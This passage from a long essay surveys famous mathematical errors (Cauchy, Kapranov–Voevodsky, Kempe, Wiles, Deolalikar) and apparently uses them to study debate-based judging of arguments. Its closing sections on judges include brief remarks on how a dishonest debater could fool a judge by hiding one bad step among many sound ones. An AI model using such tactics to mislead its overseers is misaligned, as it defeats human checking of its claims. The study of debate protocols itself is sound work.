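
which becomes Abel's series if we replace x with π − x, so its jump is at 0 instead of π. At 0 every remainder is zero. But Cauchy looked at the point x = 1/n, which moves towards the jump as n grows. There the remainder is close to

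∫₁^∞ (sin t / t) dt ≈ 0.62

however large n is. It never becomes small, so the series does not meet the new condition.

Flattening the picture frame tests the polyhedron proof in the same way. Cauchy's calculation used methods available in 1826, so a lack of methods does not explain the twenty-year delay.

Cauchy's wording explains part of the delay. In his sentence about the remainder, Cauchy does not say whether we choose n or α first, and each order makes one of the brackets small. A critic has to notice that the sentence could mean two things, and in 1826 mathematicians had no separate names for them. The counterexample was also open to argument, because Joseph Fourier, whose work on heat had made such series familiar, described graphs of this kind as separate pieces joined by vertical lines, which makes the jump look less like a break. Abel's retreat to power series also let people go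 on working without knowing what was wrong. We don't know how many of them looked for the fault and failed, so the delay is weak evidence about how hard it was to find.

### Was the theorem true as Cauchy meant it?

On a rival reading, Abel's series was never a counterexample. Cauchy often wrote about infinitesimals, numbers that are not zero but are smaller than any ordinary positive number. Later mathematicians usually took this as loose talk about quantities that shrink towards zero. But in the 1960s, Abraham Robinson constructed a consistent number system that contains infinitesimals and infinitely large numbers. If Cauchy required a series to converge at those extra points too, then sin x + ½ sin 2x + … fails his condition at x = 1/n for infinitely large n, and the theorem is correct.

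Bascelli and colleagues defend this reading of the 1853 paper. They argue that the word *toujours* would add nothing if x were always an ordinary number, because the 1821 theorem already required convergence at every ordinary x. Cauchy also never distinguishes the two orders of choice that separate uniform from pointwise convergence today, but he does refer to infinitely large numbers and substitutes x = 1/n. However, he also says that the remainder must be smaller than a number ε "as small as one wishes", which sounds like an ordinary limit. *Historical infinitesimalists and modern historiography of infinitesimals* (2022) quotes a critic who argues from such wording that Cauchy was describing a limit process.

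The historian Enrico Giusti offered a compromise, in which an infinitesimal stands for a sequence of ordinary numbers approaching zero. This reading also leads to uniform convergence. But Cauchy assumes that one of his infinite numbers, n′, is larger than another, n, and sequences cannot always be compared. For example, neither 1, 2, 3, 4, … nor 0, 3, 2, 5, … stays ahead of the other.

The infinitesimal reading fits the 1853 paper better than the 1821 textbook. Bascelli and colleagues accept that Cauchy may have meant ordinary convergence in 1821, when he did not use *toujours*, and in that case Abel was right. The 1821 proof also has a gap on either reading. If n is infinitely large, sₙ is a sum of infinitely many terms, and its continuity is no longer obvious. Robinson's theory can fill this gap, but nobody could have known that in 1821.

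### A theorem about spaces and arrows

The second case concerns homotopy type. Two spaces have the same homotopy type if, roughly, each can deform into the other, with squashing allowed but no tearing. A solid disc has the same homotopy type as a single point, but a circle does not, because a loop around the circle cannot shrink to a point within it.

One way to describe a space is to list its points, then the paths between points, then the deformations of one path into another, then the deformations between those deformations, and so on. An ∞-groupoid is an algebraic structure with the same pattern: objects, arrows between objects, arrows between arrows, and so on, all of them reversible. Alexander Grothendieck proposed that ∞-groupoids and homotopy types contain the same information. Voevodskii and Kapranov announced a way to carry out this idea in *∞-Groupoids as a model for a homotopy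 category* and published the longer version in *∞-groupoids and homotopy types* (Kapranov and Voevodsky, 1991).

The difficulty is how strictly the algebra should hold. With three consecutive paths, joining the first two and then adding the third gives the same route as joining the last two first, but with different timing, so the results are different paths that can be deformed into each other. These results are equal in a strict ∞-groupoid. In a weak one, they are related only by the deformation, and the deformations must satisfy further rules, and so on without end. Kapranov and Voevodsky claimed that the strict kind was enough. Chanavat and Hadzihasanovic (2025) point out in *Semi-strictification of (∞, n)-categories* that if this had been true, there would have been little reason to study the weak kind.

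### Simpson's counterexample

In 1998 Simpson, in *Homotopy types of strict 3-groupoids*, showed that strict groupoids cannot fully describe the surface of an ordinary ball. The central argument is short. Let a and b be deformations that begin and end with the path that stays at one point, and let e be the deformation that changes nothing. There are two ways of combining a with b, which Simpson writes as ∗₀ and ∗₁. We can think of them as placing the deformations side by side or one above the other. In a strict groupoid, a two-by-two block of deformations gives exactly the same result whether we combine its rows or its columns first:

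(a ∗₀ b) ∗₁ (c ∗₀ d) = (a ∗₁ c) ∗₀ (b ∗₁ d)

Filling two of the four places with e gives

a ∗₁ b = (a ∗₀ e) ∗₁ (e ∗₀ b) = (a ∗₁ e) ∗₀ (e ∗₁ b) = a ∗₀ b

and putting e in the other two places gives

a ∗₁ b = (e ∗₀ a) ∗₁ (b ∗₀ e) = (e ∗₁ b) ∗₀ (a ∗₁ e) = b ∗₀ a

So a ∗₀ b and b ∗₀ a are equal. In an actual space, we swap a and b by sliding one around the other, and we can go clockwise or anticlockwise. On the surface of a ball, the two slides differ, and this difference is part of the surface's homotopy type. A strict groupoid records only that the order does not matter, so it loses this information.

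Other mathematicians had published similar results, but none of these refuted Kapranov and Voevodsky's claim. Ronald Brown and Philip Higgins had assumed that every arrow has an exact inverse, which Kapranov and Voevodsky did not require. Clemens Berger had considered only the standard way of turning a groupoid into a space, but Kapranov and Voevodsky had built their own. Simpson therefore proved his result for every method of turning strict groupoids into spaces that preserves the homotopy groups, which describe loops and their higher-dimensional versions algebraically. He concluded that if two propositions in the 1991 paper were true, its main corollary was false.

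That narrowed the search to three statements, but Simpson could not identify which line of the paper was wrong. Hadzihasanovic (2020) writes in *Diagrammatic sets and rewriting in weak higher categories* that the paper gave too few details, in a notoriously intricate subject.

### Fifteen years of disbelief

Voevodsky won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, in 2002 for other work. He described the dispute in a March 2014 lecture at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. He recalled that he and Kapranov had already considered a similar objection and convinced each other that it did not apply (Voevodsky 2014, *Univalent Foundations*). He was sure they were right "until the Fall of 2013 (!!)".

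He gave two reasons why the error had lasted. First, Simpson had not shown where the proof went wrong, so it was unclear whether the mistake was in the theorem or in the counterexample. Joachim Kock likewise writes in *Weak identity arrows in higher categories* that one of the two papers had to contain an error. The second reason was the reputation of the theorem's two authors, who were both well known by 1998. Other mathematicians responded to Simpson's paper by quietly dropping the theorem, and nobody challenged its authors in person.

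After 2013 Voevodsky told Siobhan Roberts that the result was "plainly wrong", in Nautilus' *In Mathematics, Mistakes Aren’t What They Used to Be*. He said he and his coauthor had proved the claim in all the difficult cases but never checked the simple one, where it was false. He also added a warning to his list of publications, crediting Simpson with the refutation. His change of mind settled that the theorem was false, but he did not identify a false step in the proof in either the lecture or the interview.

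Specialists had to do that. In an appendix to *Non-unital polygraphs form a presheaf category* (2017), Simon Henry traced the trouble to Lemma 3.4 of the 1991 paper. The lemma claims that combining diagrams from a given collection always produces a diagram already in the collection. Henry's simplest counterexample is a pair of arrows joined end to end. They combine into one longer arrow, but the collection contains only the two separate ones. He thought this fault was easy to fix, but that fixing it would only expose more serious ones. The underlying reason, he wrote in *Regular polygraphs and the Simpson conjecture* (2018), was that Kapranov and Voevodsky had underestimated how complicated such diagrams can be.

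Three years after Henry's appendix, in the online discussion *Homotopy hypothesis*, Hadzihasanovic (2020) quoted the sentence where the proof fails. It says that a series of elementary changes connects two particular diagrams. He gave an example in which no such series exists, which turned Simpson's global counterexample into a local one. Sliding a clockwise around b and sliding it anticlockwise can give different diagrams. The strict rules make the two slides equal, but no series of elementary changes turns one diagram into the other.

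Hadzihasanovic also proved a version of the first half of the 1991 argument, which goes from spaces to diagrams. The fatal error therefore lay in the second half, which goes from diagrams to strict groupoids. He had known about the error for some time, and wrote it up after that discussion showed him that others were interested. Kock said in the same discussion that he had worked for several years on a related conjecture without getting far enough into the proof to see the error. The delay was due partly to the difficulty of the subject and partly to the fact that people had already stopped using the theorem, so they had little to gain by finding a mistake in it.

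The same authors had published a companion paper in 1991, subtitled "list of results". One of those results gives a procedure for making diagrams from polytopes, the higher-dimensional relatives of polyhedra. *Framed Polytopes and Higher Categories* (2025) gives counterexamples to that result.

Simpson's counterexample also suggested a repair, more than twenty years before anyone identified in print the sentence where the proof fails. His argument depends on e being an exact identity, so he proposed relaxing the rules for identities and keeping the others exact. Chanavat and Hadzihasanovic have now proved a version of his proposal for suitably shaped diagrams.

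### The second error

Voevodsky's lecture also describes a mistake that was found in the opposite way. In 1986 Spencer Bloch published an influential paper on motivic cohomology, a theory that applies ideas from topology to the solutions of algebraic equations. Andrei Suslin soon found a mistake in the proof of its first lemma. The replacement proof was thirty pages long instead of a paragraph, did not appear until 1993, and took many more years to be accepted. Voevodsky, Suslin and Eric Friedlander avoided the lemma by relying on a paper that Voevodsky had written in 1992–93.

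That paper also had a faulty lemma. From 1993 several groups studied the paper in seminars and used it in their work without noticing the error. In 1999–2000 Voevodsky lectured on the material while Pierre Deligne, another Fields medallist, took notes and checked every step. Voevodsky discovered the mistake only then. He could not repair the lemma, but he proved a weaker one that was enough for all the applications, and published the corrected argument in 2006.

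In this case the error was found first, and nobody needed a rival proof to be persuaded. The seminars are better evidence about critics than the silence over the 1991 theorem, because the participants were studying the paper and depended on it. Voevodsky's explanation was that a difficult technical argument by a trusted author "is hardly ever checked in detail" if it resembles arguments known to be correct. As far as anyone knows, Deligne was no less inclined to trust Voevodsky, but he checked each step.

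The experience frightened Voevodsky. He was then developing a theory he expected to be much harder to check, and he asked who would find his mistakes if mistakes in simpler arguments took years to surface. Around 2000 he began looking for a practical proof assistant, a program like Lean, and found none. Carlos Simpson was one of the few mathematicians then working on computer checking.

Voevodsky decided that part of the problem was the language mathematicians use for proofs. He spent years developing a new foundation for mathematics that suited both people and computers, and by 2014 he was doing his own mathematics with a proof assistant. He said he no longer had to worry about how to convince others that his arguments were correct. He had already begun this work when he changed his mind about the 1991 theorem. He told Roberts that the change was "just like a little present" because it strengthened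 his case.

He also blamed competition. He told Roberts that a mathematician who writes out every detail may lose the result to a rival who does not, and that students then copy the shorter style in good faith. When a proof has fewer details, a critic has fewer steps to attack.

### Two arguments and one judge

A judge of the dispute in 1999 would have had Kapranov and Voevodsky's 1991 proof and Simpson's counterexample to its conclusion, both by capable mathematicians and neither with a known flaw. One of them had to contain an error, but under Barnes and colleagues' rule that an argument stands until someone finds a flaw in it, both would be correct. If the judge instead required one side to find a flaw in the other's argument, that side would lose, so the verdict would depend on whose argument came first.

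A judge could do better by asking which argument was easier to check. Simpson wrote out his definitions and proved a proposition that the 1991 paper had left to the reader. He also explained, in a few lines of algebra, why strict groupoids fail. An argument that spells out its details and survives criticism deserves more trust than one that omits them. This is only a rule of thumb, and a dishonest debater could learn to exploit it by writing many sound lines around one bad one.

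Abel's readers had an easier task, since they could calculate the sum of his series at a few points and see that it jumped. That showed them which side was wrong, but Cauchy's proof still looked sound. If Cauchy's defender had asked them where the mistake was, most of them couldn't have said.

In both disputes, a critic could have found the error by following the counterexample through the proof, as Bob does with the false count of primes. Cauchy's critics needed to ask whether he chose n or α first. Kapranov and Voevodsky's critics needed to ask, at each stage of the construction, whether the clockwise and anticlockwise slides were still different. The slides are different on the ball and equal in the strict groupoid, so some step in between must have made them equal. Unlike Bob, who knows from the start to ask for the number of primes, these critics had to discover what to ask. Specialists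 eventually found both flaws, so neither proof was an obfuscated argument in the strict sense, but a debate with a fixed number of turns would have ended long before then.

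## Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem

In 1890 Percy Heawood found the false step in Alfred Kempe's proof that four colours are enough for any map. He had no counterexample, because the theorem is true and no map needs five colours. Simpson, by contrast, had a counterexample to the 1991 theorem but could not say which step of its proof was false.

### The map problem

In 1852 Francis Guthrie noticed that he needed only four colours for a map of the counties of England, and asked whether four would be enough for every map. *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem* (Wilson, 2016) traces the question from there to its answer in 1976. Neighbouring regions must have different colours. Arthur Cayley's *On the Colouring of Maps* (1879) defines two areas as neighbours if they touch along a line, but not if they touch only at a point. If touching at a point counted, a map divided like a pie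 into ten slices would need ten colours.

Kempe, a London barrister who had studied under Cayley, published his proof in 1879. It begins with Euler's formula. Cayley had shown that it is enough to consider maps in which exactly three boundary lines meet at each meeting point. Suppose such a map has V meeting points, E boundary lines and F regions, counting the area outside as a region. Each line has two ends, so 3V = 2E. Multiplying V − E + F = 2 by 6 and replacing 6V with 4E gives

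6F − 2E = 12

Each line is a side of two regions, so 2E is the total number of sides. Adding up 6 minus the number of sides for every region therefore gives 12. That total could not be positive if every region had six or more sides. So every map has a region with at most five sides, and hence at most five neighbours.

Kempe imagined sticking a paper patch over such a region and extending the surrounding boundaries until they met at a point on the patch. This leaves a map with one region fewer. He repeated the process until only a few regions remained, coloured those, and then put the others back in reverse order. A restored region X has a colour available unless its neighbours already use all four, which requires at least four neighbours.

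### One swap works and two can fail

For the remaining cases, Kempe invented a method that mathematicians still use. A red–green chain consists of a red region and every red or green region that you can reach from it without crossing any other colour. Swapping red and green throughout the chain keeps the colouring valid, because every region that borders the chain is blue or yellow.

Kempe's proof is correct in the case where X has four neighbours, coloured red, blue, green and yellow in that order around it. If the red and green neighbours are in different red–green chains, we swap the two colours in the chain that contains the red neighbour. That neighbour turns green, and X can be red. If they are in the same chain, that chain and X together form a ring with the blue neighbour on one side and the yellow neighbour on the other. A blue–yellow chain cannot cross the ring, so we can swap the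 colours in the blue neighbour's chain without affecting the yellow neighbour. The blue neighbour turns yellow, and X can be blue.

With five neighbours, one colour appears twice. A single swap is enough in most arrangements. The hard case has neighbours A, B, C, D and E, coloured green, red, green, blue and yellow in order, where a red–blue chain joins B to D and a red–yellow chain joins B to E. Kempe got rid of green with two swaps:

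1. Swap the green–blue chain that contains A. The red–yellow chain separates A from D, so D stays blue.
2. Swap the green–yellow chain that contains C. The red–blue chain separates C from E, so E stays yellow.

A is now blue and C is yellow, so Kempe concluded that X could be green. Each swap is valid on its own, but the first can destroy the barrier that the second depends on.

Heawood demonstrated this on a map of 25 regions. Later mathematicians found smaller examples, including the nine-region map that corresponds to MathWorld's *Fritsch Graph*. No map with fewer than nine regions will do. Here is one way for Kempe's method to fail on it:

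| Region | Neighbours | Start | After swap 1 | After swap 2 | A valid colouring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | A, B, C, D, E | blank | blank | blank | green |
| A | X, B, E, P | green | blue | blue | red |
| B | X, A, C, P, Q | red | red | red | blue |
| C | X, B, D, Q | green | green | yellow | red |
| D | X, C, E, Q, R | blue | blue | blue | blue |
| E | X, A, D, P, R | yellow | yellow | green | yellow |
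| P | A, B, E, Q, R | blue | green | yellow | green |
| Q | B, C, D, P, R | yellow | yellow | green | yellow |
| R | D, E, P, Q | red | red | red | red |

At the start, the red–blue chain runs B, P, R, D and the red–yellow chain runs B, Q, R, E. The first swap turns A blue and P green. This breaks the red–blue chain that separated C from E, so C's green–yellow chain now runs C, Q, P, E. The second swap then turns C yellow and E green, and X still has neighbours of all four colours. Starting with C fails in the same way, with green ending up on D. Making both swaps at once also fails, because P and Q share a boundary and both turn green.

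The four-neighbour case avoids this problem because the barrier is red and green while the swap involves only blue and yellow. With five neighbours, both barriers contain red, so they can cross at a red region such as R. Each swap can then recolour a region in the other barrier. As Heawood put it, either swap "prevents the other from being of any avail".

The last column shows that four colours are enough for this map. The example is therefore a local counterexample, which refutes the claim that Kempe's two swaps always free a colour but does not refute the theorem. *Snarks from a Kaszonyi perspective* (2013) makes the same point about Heawood's map.

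### Why the error lasted eleven years

Anyone who tested Kempe's method on a few maps would probably have seen it work. *How false is Kempe's proof of the Four Color Theorem?* (Gethner, Kallichanda and colleagues, 2009) reports that five groups programmed the method separately and tried all 362,880 orderings of the regions in a nine-region map. The method failed on about 14% of the orderings in four groups' versions and on 3.6% in the fifth. On Heawood's own map, the failure rates in large random samples ranged from about 0.4% to 7%. To find a failure, a critic needed both a suitable map and an unlucky partial colouring of it.

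Kempe's presentation did not help readers find the error. Sipka observes in *Alfred Bray Kempe's "Proof" of the Four-Color Theorem* that Kempe's paper is almost all prose and that none of its sixteen diagrams shows the argument at work on a difficult map. But a worked example might not have exposed the error, since Sipka gives one in which the two swaps do exactly what Kempe expected.

Kempe also had eminent supporters. Cayley was at the height of his influence when he encouraged Kempe to publish (Crilly 2005, *Arthur Cayley FRS and the four-colour map problem*). J. J. Sylvester commissioned the paper for his new *American Journal of Mathematics*. William Story read it before publication and simplified parts of it, according to MacTutor's *The four colour theorem*. Story evidently studied the argument with some care and still missed the flaw. This is better evidence that the flaw was hard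 to see than the silence of people who may never have read the paper.

Kempe's error was harder to notice because the theorem is true. Abel's readers could add up his series and see the jump, but nobody could draw a map that needed five colours, and every failed attempt would have looked like support for Kempe. Little other mathematics relied on the theorem, so the mistake had few consequences that might have exposed it. Some people treated the problem as a puzzle. A headmaster set it as a challenge to his school in 1886, and a journal printed a "solution" by the Bishop of London in 1889.

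The dispute ended quickly once Heawood had located the error. Kempe himself reported it to the London Mathematical Society and said he could not correct it. He could try his method on Heawood's map and see it fail, whereas Voevodsky, who took fifteen years to accept Simpson's counterexample, had to choose between two long arguments. Other mathematicians were slower to hear about Kempe's error. In 1896 Charles de la Vallée Poussin found it again with a map of 15 regions, apparently without knowing about Heawood's paper.

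### Tait's proof

The Edinburgh physicist Peter Guthrie Tait published a different proof in 1880. He showed that colouring the regions of a map with four colours is equivalent to colouring its boundary lines with three so that all three colours appear at every point where lines meet. The region colours, numbered 1 to 4, determine the line colours. A line gets the first colour if it separates 1 from 2 or 3 from 4, the second if it separates 1 from 3 or 2 from 4, and the third otherwise.

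This equivalence is correct and still useful. Tait then assumed without proof that there is always a closed route along the boundary lines that visits every meeting point exactly once. Given such a route, we can colour its lines alternately with two colours, because the number of meeting points is even, and give the third colour to all the other lines. Julius Petersen showed in 1891 that the proof was faulty, and in 1946 W. T. Tutte found a map of the relevant kind with no such route.

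Brent (2021), in *Some instructive mathematical errors*, notes that Kempe's proof and Tait's each stood for eleven years. He distinguishes proofs like these, whose theorems were later proved in another way, from proofs that their authors repaired. Other flawed proofs stood longer. In 1808 Legendre published a flawed proof that sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, … contain infinitely many primes. Peter Gustav Lejeune Dirichlet gave a correct proof in 1837, but nobody pointed out that one of Legendre's lemmas was false until Athanase Dupré did in 1859. Max Dehn's 1910 proof of a lemma in topology stood until Hellmuth Kneser found a gap in 1929, and the lemma had no complete proof until 1956. We can't infer from famous cases like these how common it is for flawed proofs to stand for years.

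### What survived

Heawood described his paper as "rather destructive than constructive", but he also used Kempe's chains to prove that five colours are always enough. If X has five neighbours of five different colours, we look at the first and third. If they are in different chains of their two colours, swapping the colours in one of those chains frees a colour for X. If they are in the same chain, that chain separates the second neighbour from the fourth, so we can free a colour by swapping the second and fourth neighbours' colours in the chain containing the second. The four-neighbour argument still works because the separating chain and the swapped chain have no colour in common.

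Kempe's plan for proving the four-colour theorem also survived. Every map must contain a region with two, three, four or five sides. Kempe tried to show that each of these shapes is reducible, meaning that any four-colouring of the rest of the map can be extended to it, after swapping some colours if necessary. His argument failed only for the five-sided region, so later mathematicians replaced the pentagon with larger groups of regions.

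To show that a list covers every map, they used the total of 12 from Kempe's first step. Each region gets a charge of 6 minus its number of sides, and the charges add up to this total. In 1904 Paul Wernicke proved that a map with no region of fewer than five sides must have a pentagon next to another pentagon or to a hexagon. If it did not, all five neighbours of every pentagon would have at least seven sides, and each pentagon could give a fifth of its charge to each neighbour, leaving itself with zero. A seven-sided region starts at −1 and would need at least six pentagons around it to become positive, but then two of those pentagons would touch. Larger regions stay negative. So the total could not be positive, which is a contradiction because moving charge between regions cannot change the total from 12.

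George Birkhoff showed in 1913 that a cluster of four pentagons is reducible. The ring of six regions around the cluster can be coloured in 31 essentially different ways. Sixteen of these colourings extend to the pentagons directly, and the other fifteen extend after colour swaps. A ring of fourteen regions has 199,291 such colourings, which is why Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken needed a computer.

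### Checking the 1976 proof

Appel and Haken, working with John Koch at the University of Illinois, completed their proof in 1976 after about 1,200 hours of computer time. The published version has 1,482 reducible configurations. Many mathematicians were uneasy about the use of a computer, but Appel and Haken had done much of the work by hand, using 487 rules for moving charge and examining about 10,000 neighbourhoods.

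Before Appel and Haken announced the result, Appel's daughter Laurel spent a month checking 700 pages of details. According to Wilson, she found about 800 mistakes, most of them typing errors, and corrected all but fifty herself. Repairing those fifty took five days. Haken found this reassuring, because a configuration that turned out not to be reducible could usually be replaced by others.

In the early 1980s Ulrich Schmidt, a German engineering student, checked about 40% of the part done by hand and found a more serious mistake, which took Haken two weeks to correct. Rumours spread that the proof had failed. Appel and Haken answered the rumours in a 1986 article, and in 1989 they published a book that corrected all the errors known by then.

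Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas tried to check the proof in the 1990s and gave up after a week. They were less worried about the computer calculations than about the charge rules, which nobody had independently checked in full. They then spent a year writing a new proof on the same plan, which they published in 1997. It needs only 633 configurations and 32 rules, and a computer can check both parts in a few hours. Georges Gonthier later turned their version into a formal proof with the proof assistant Coq, which left little reason to doubt that the theorem was true. Wilson dates the formal proof to September 2004, though most accounts give 2005.

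Mathematicians still build on the method. In *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations* (2026), Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues use more than 8,200 configurations to prove a stronger theorem, which lets a computer colour large maps much faster. They note that every correct proof so far has relied on Kempe's colour swaps and computer checks. They have not produced a formal proof, and expect readers to check their method and run the code.

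### Judging the conclusion or the proof

Suppose that in 1885 a judge had to decide whether four colours are always enough. Kempe argues that they are, nobody finds a flaw, and the judge agrees with him. Scoring that verdict against the truth would mark it correct without revealing that the two swaps can interfere. A judge who learned from such scores would come to trust arguments like Kempe's, including those with false conclusions.

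Adding Heawood to the debate makes the verdict worse. If the question is whether four colours are enough, he is on the dishonest side, even though his objection is sound. He shows that a step in Kempe's proof fails, the judge confirms it on the map, and Kempe loses. Because the judge has only two answers to choose from, the objection moves the judge from the right answer to the wrong one. The complexity result for perfect debaters does not exclude this, because a perfect debater in Kempe's place would have given a correct proof, which nobody had for another 86 years.

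The judge could ask instead whether Kempe's argument proves the theorem. Heawood is then the honest debater, and his map shows that it doesn't. But if the judge had asked the same question about Appel and Haken's draft, a critic could have won by pointing to any of the mistakes they later repaired in days. The judge also needs to know whether an error can be repaired, which can be much harder to establish than the error itself.

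Kempe's own error is an example. From the same starting position, two different swaps give the valid colouring in the table, first of the red–green chain at B and then of the green–blue chain there. In 1935 Irving Kittell studied further swaps of this kind for cases where Kempe's method gets stuck. MathWorld's *Errera Graph* reports that in 2026 Xie and Bowling found explicit repairs for one well-known map and some variations of it. Nobody has proved that such repairs work for every map.

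## Two errors found within weeks

The flaw in Kempe's short paper on map colouring went unnoticed for eleven years. Specialists needed only weeks to find errors in two much longer and harder arguments, Andrew Wiles's 1993 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and Vinay Deolalikar's 2010 manuscript on whether the classes P and NP are the same. Wiles later repaired his proof, but nobody has repaired Deolalikar's argument.

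### What Wiles claimed

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Wiles worked on it alone for seven years and announced a proof in Cambridge in June 1993. His argument was about elliptic curves, which are equations such as y² + y = x³ − x². For a prime p, we can count the pairs of numbers x and y from 0 to p − 1 for which the two sides leave the same remainder when divided by p:

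| Prime p | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs that work | 4 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| p minus the number of pairs | −2 | −1 | 1 | −2 |

The bottom row also appears in a series that begins

q − 2q² − q³ + 2q⁴ + q⁵ + 2q⁶ − 2q⁷ + …

as the coefficients of q², q³, q⁵ and q⁷. This series is a modular form, a kind of function with a great deal of symmetry. An elliptic curve is modular if some modular form matches its counts in this way.

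Ken Ribet had proved in 1986 that if Fermat's equation had a solution, the elliptic curve y² = x(x − aⁿ)(x + bⁿ) would not be modular. Darmon (2007) explains in *A Proof of the Full Shimura-Taniyama-Weil Conjecture Is Announced* that Wiles claimed all semistable elliptic curves are modular. This curve would be semistable, so Wiles's claim implies that no solution exists.

### The question Wiles could not answer

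Wiles submitted about 200 pages to the journal *Inventiones Mathematicae*, whose editor divided them among six reviewers. Nautilus' *How Math's Most Famous Proof Nearly Broke* (2015) describes how one reviewer, Nick Katz, spent two months going through his part line by line with Luc Illusie. When they could not follow a step, Katz emailed Wiles, who supplied a fix. In late August one of Wiles's answers did not satisfy them, and when he looked again, he saw that he could not justify the step.

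The step concerned an upper bound on the size of a Selmer group. Wiles had a collection of candidates that met certain conditions anything coming from a modular form must meet, and he had to show that all of them came from modular forms. The Selmer group measures how much room there is for extra candidates, so he needed to show that it was small enough.

For this he used an Euler system, a technique that Victor Kolyvagin had introduced and Matthias Flach had begun to adapt to this kind of problem. An Euler system is a large family of linked objects, each of which restricts what the Selmer group can contain. Together, enough of these restrictions give the bound, provided the objects are linked correctly. Wiles had not constructed the whole family, so his bound did not follow.

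The later proof showed that the bound was true, so Katz could never have found a counterexample. He didn't need one, because he was asking Wiles to justify the bound, which Wiles could not yet do.

Readers who asked no questions might well have missed this. The blogger mathbabe (2012), in *what is a proof*, points out that a written proof gives readers no chance to say they don't understand. They cannot tell whether the fault is in the proof or in themselves, and with an author as good as Wiles they may well blame themselves. A reader can test this with little effort by emailing the author, who either supplies the missing detail or fails to. The debate rules of Barnes and colleagues would have given Katz no credit for such a question.

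The method also relied on Wiles's honesty and on his reviewers' expertise. A dishonest author could have kept sending plausible answers, and a less expert reviewer might have accepted one.

### Avoiding the gap

Wiles told few people about the problem. By December there were rumours, and other mathematicians wanted to see the manuscript to try to fix it. He did not release it, and asked his former student Richard Taylor for help. They tried small corrections first, then other approaches. In September 1994, close to giving up, Wiles took a last look at why his method had failed. He saw that the method contained what he needed to revive an approach he had abandoned three years earlier.

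Wiles already knew that he could get the bound without an Euler system if certain rings built from modular forms were complete intersections. Roughly, this means that a ring can be defined using only as many equations as variables. He and Taylor enlarged the rings by allowing for carefully chosen extra primes, and showed that the larger rings approach one whose variables satisfy no equations. Removing the extra freedom imposes one equation for each variable, so the original ring is a complete intersection.

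Katz and Illusie found the gap in about two months, but Wiles and Taylor needed more than a year to get round it. Faltings (1995), in *The Proof of Fermat's Last Theorem by R. Taylor and A. Wiles*, says that their joint paper "does not close this gap but circumvents it". The complete proof appeared in May 1995, and a formal proof followed in 2026.

### Deolalikar's manuscript

Deolalikar, a researcher at HP Labs, sent his manuscript to a few specialists in the summer of 2010. Somebody leaked it, and a blog made it public on 7 August. Lipton and Regan (2013) describe the response in *The Claimant, the Readers, and the Crowd*. Richard Lipton wrote about the manuscript on his own blog the next day, and his colleague Ken Regan began to suspect one of its main flaws after about forty minutes of reading. Hundreds of comments followed, and a wiki listed the objections. Within two weeks, readers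 had found what still seem to be all the major problems.

The manuscript was about satisfiability, or SAT. A formula such as "(x or y) and (not x or z)" has variables that can be 1 (true) or 0 (false). The problem is to decide whether some choice of values makes the whole formula true. In k-SAT, each bracket contains k terms. 2-SAT can be solved in polynomial time, but a polynomial-time method for k-SAT with any k of 3 or more would prove that P = NP.

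Deolalikar assumed that P = NP and tried to derive a contradiction. He used a theorem from finite model theory, the study of what logical formulas can express about finite structures. By this theorem, any polynomial-time procedure can be written as a formula that applies a rule repeatedly until nothing changes. He argued that such procedures can produce only sets of solutions with fairly short descriptions. But the solutions of large random k-SAT formulas can form a huge number of widely separated clusters, and he argued that for k of 9 or more, these solution sets have no short description.

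Neil Immerman, whose theorem the manuscript relied on, found a serious error in this use of logic. Lipton (2010) published Immerman's letter on 12 August in *Fatal Flaws in Deolalikar's Proof?*. Deolalikar had allowed only rules that build up a set of single items, and had assumed that no stage of the process depends on the items' order. Polynomial-time procedures don't have to obey either restriction. For example, working out which items come before which others in a chain means building up a set of pairs.

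Deolalikar had therefore studied a class smaller than P. Anuj Dawar commented that procedures in this class could not determine whether a number of items was odd or even. Showing that they cannot solve SAT establishes little about P. According to *P NP Buzz (message from Alasdair Urquhart)* (Davis, 2010), Dawar and Albert Atserias had already made similar but less detailed objections.

### Proving too much

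Other readers tested the argument without looking for a false step. Lipton (2010) explains the principle in *Deolalikar Responds To Issues About His P≠NP Proof*. If a proof's reasoning would work equally well for a false statement, the reasoning must contain an error.

Suppose 1,000 binary variables are divided into 100 blocks of ten, and all the variables in a block must be equal. There are 2¹⁰⁰ solutions, and any two differ in at least ten places, yet anyone can write down a solution immediately. This is an easy case of XORSAT, in which each condition requires either an odd or an even number of certain variables to equal 1. These conditions are linear equations, so a computer can solve them quickly by combining equations to eliminate variables.

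Cristopher Moore pointed out in the comments on Lipton and Regan's *Issues In The Proof That P≠NP* (2010) that large random XORSAT problems have widely separated clusters of solutions, much like those of random k-SAT. An argument that such clusters make a problem hard would imply that XORSAT is outside P, but XORSAT is in P.

The complexity theorist Ryan Williams found a version of the test that uses only SAT formulas. Start with "(x or y) and (not x or z)", and choose one of its solutions, say x = 1, y = 0, z = 1. Now reverse every appearance of the variables that equal 1, which are x and z. The new formula is "(not x or y) and (x or not z)". Each solution of the first formula has a partner:

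| Solution of the first formula (x, y, z) | Partner in the second formula |
|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0 |

Any two solutions of the first formula differ in as many places as their partners in the second, so the two sets of solutions have the same shape. But the second formula is true when every variable is 0. We can transform any formula that has a solution in the same way. Checking whether a formula is true when every variable is 0 is always easy, however complicated the shape of its solutions, so that shape alone can't make a problem hard.

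Some readers thought this was cheating, because we need a solution to know which variables to reverse. Williams replied in the comments on Lipton's *An Update On Vinay Deolalikar's "Proof"* (2010) that the change does not have to be quick to make. It only has to show that the same shape can occur in an easy problem.

Deolalikar answered that XORSAT was different because its linear equations give a short description of the solutions. One commenter called this circular, because if k-SAT were in P, its solutions might also have a short description that nobody had found, and the proof was supposed to rule this out.

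The test refutes an argument but doesn't show that its conclusion is false. Another commenter told a story about a mathematician who telephoned Serge Lang, his former supervisor, to say he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about where the zeta function equals zero. Lang asked which properties of the function he had used, then told him that another function had all of them but did not satisfy the hypothesis. The hypothesis was proved in November 2026, but Lang's objection to that argument is still sound.

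### One phrase with two meanings

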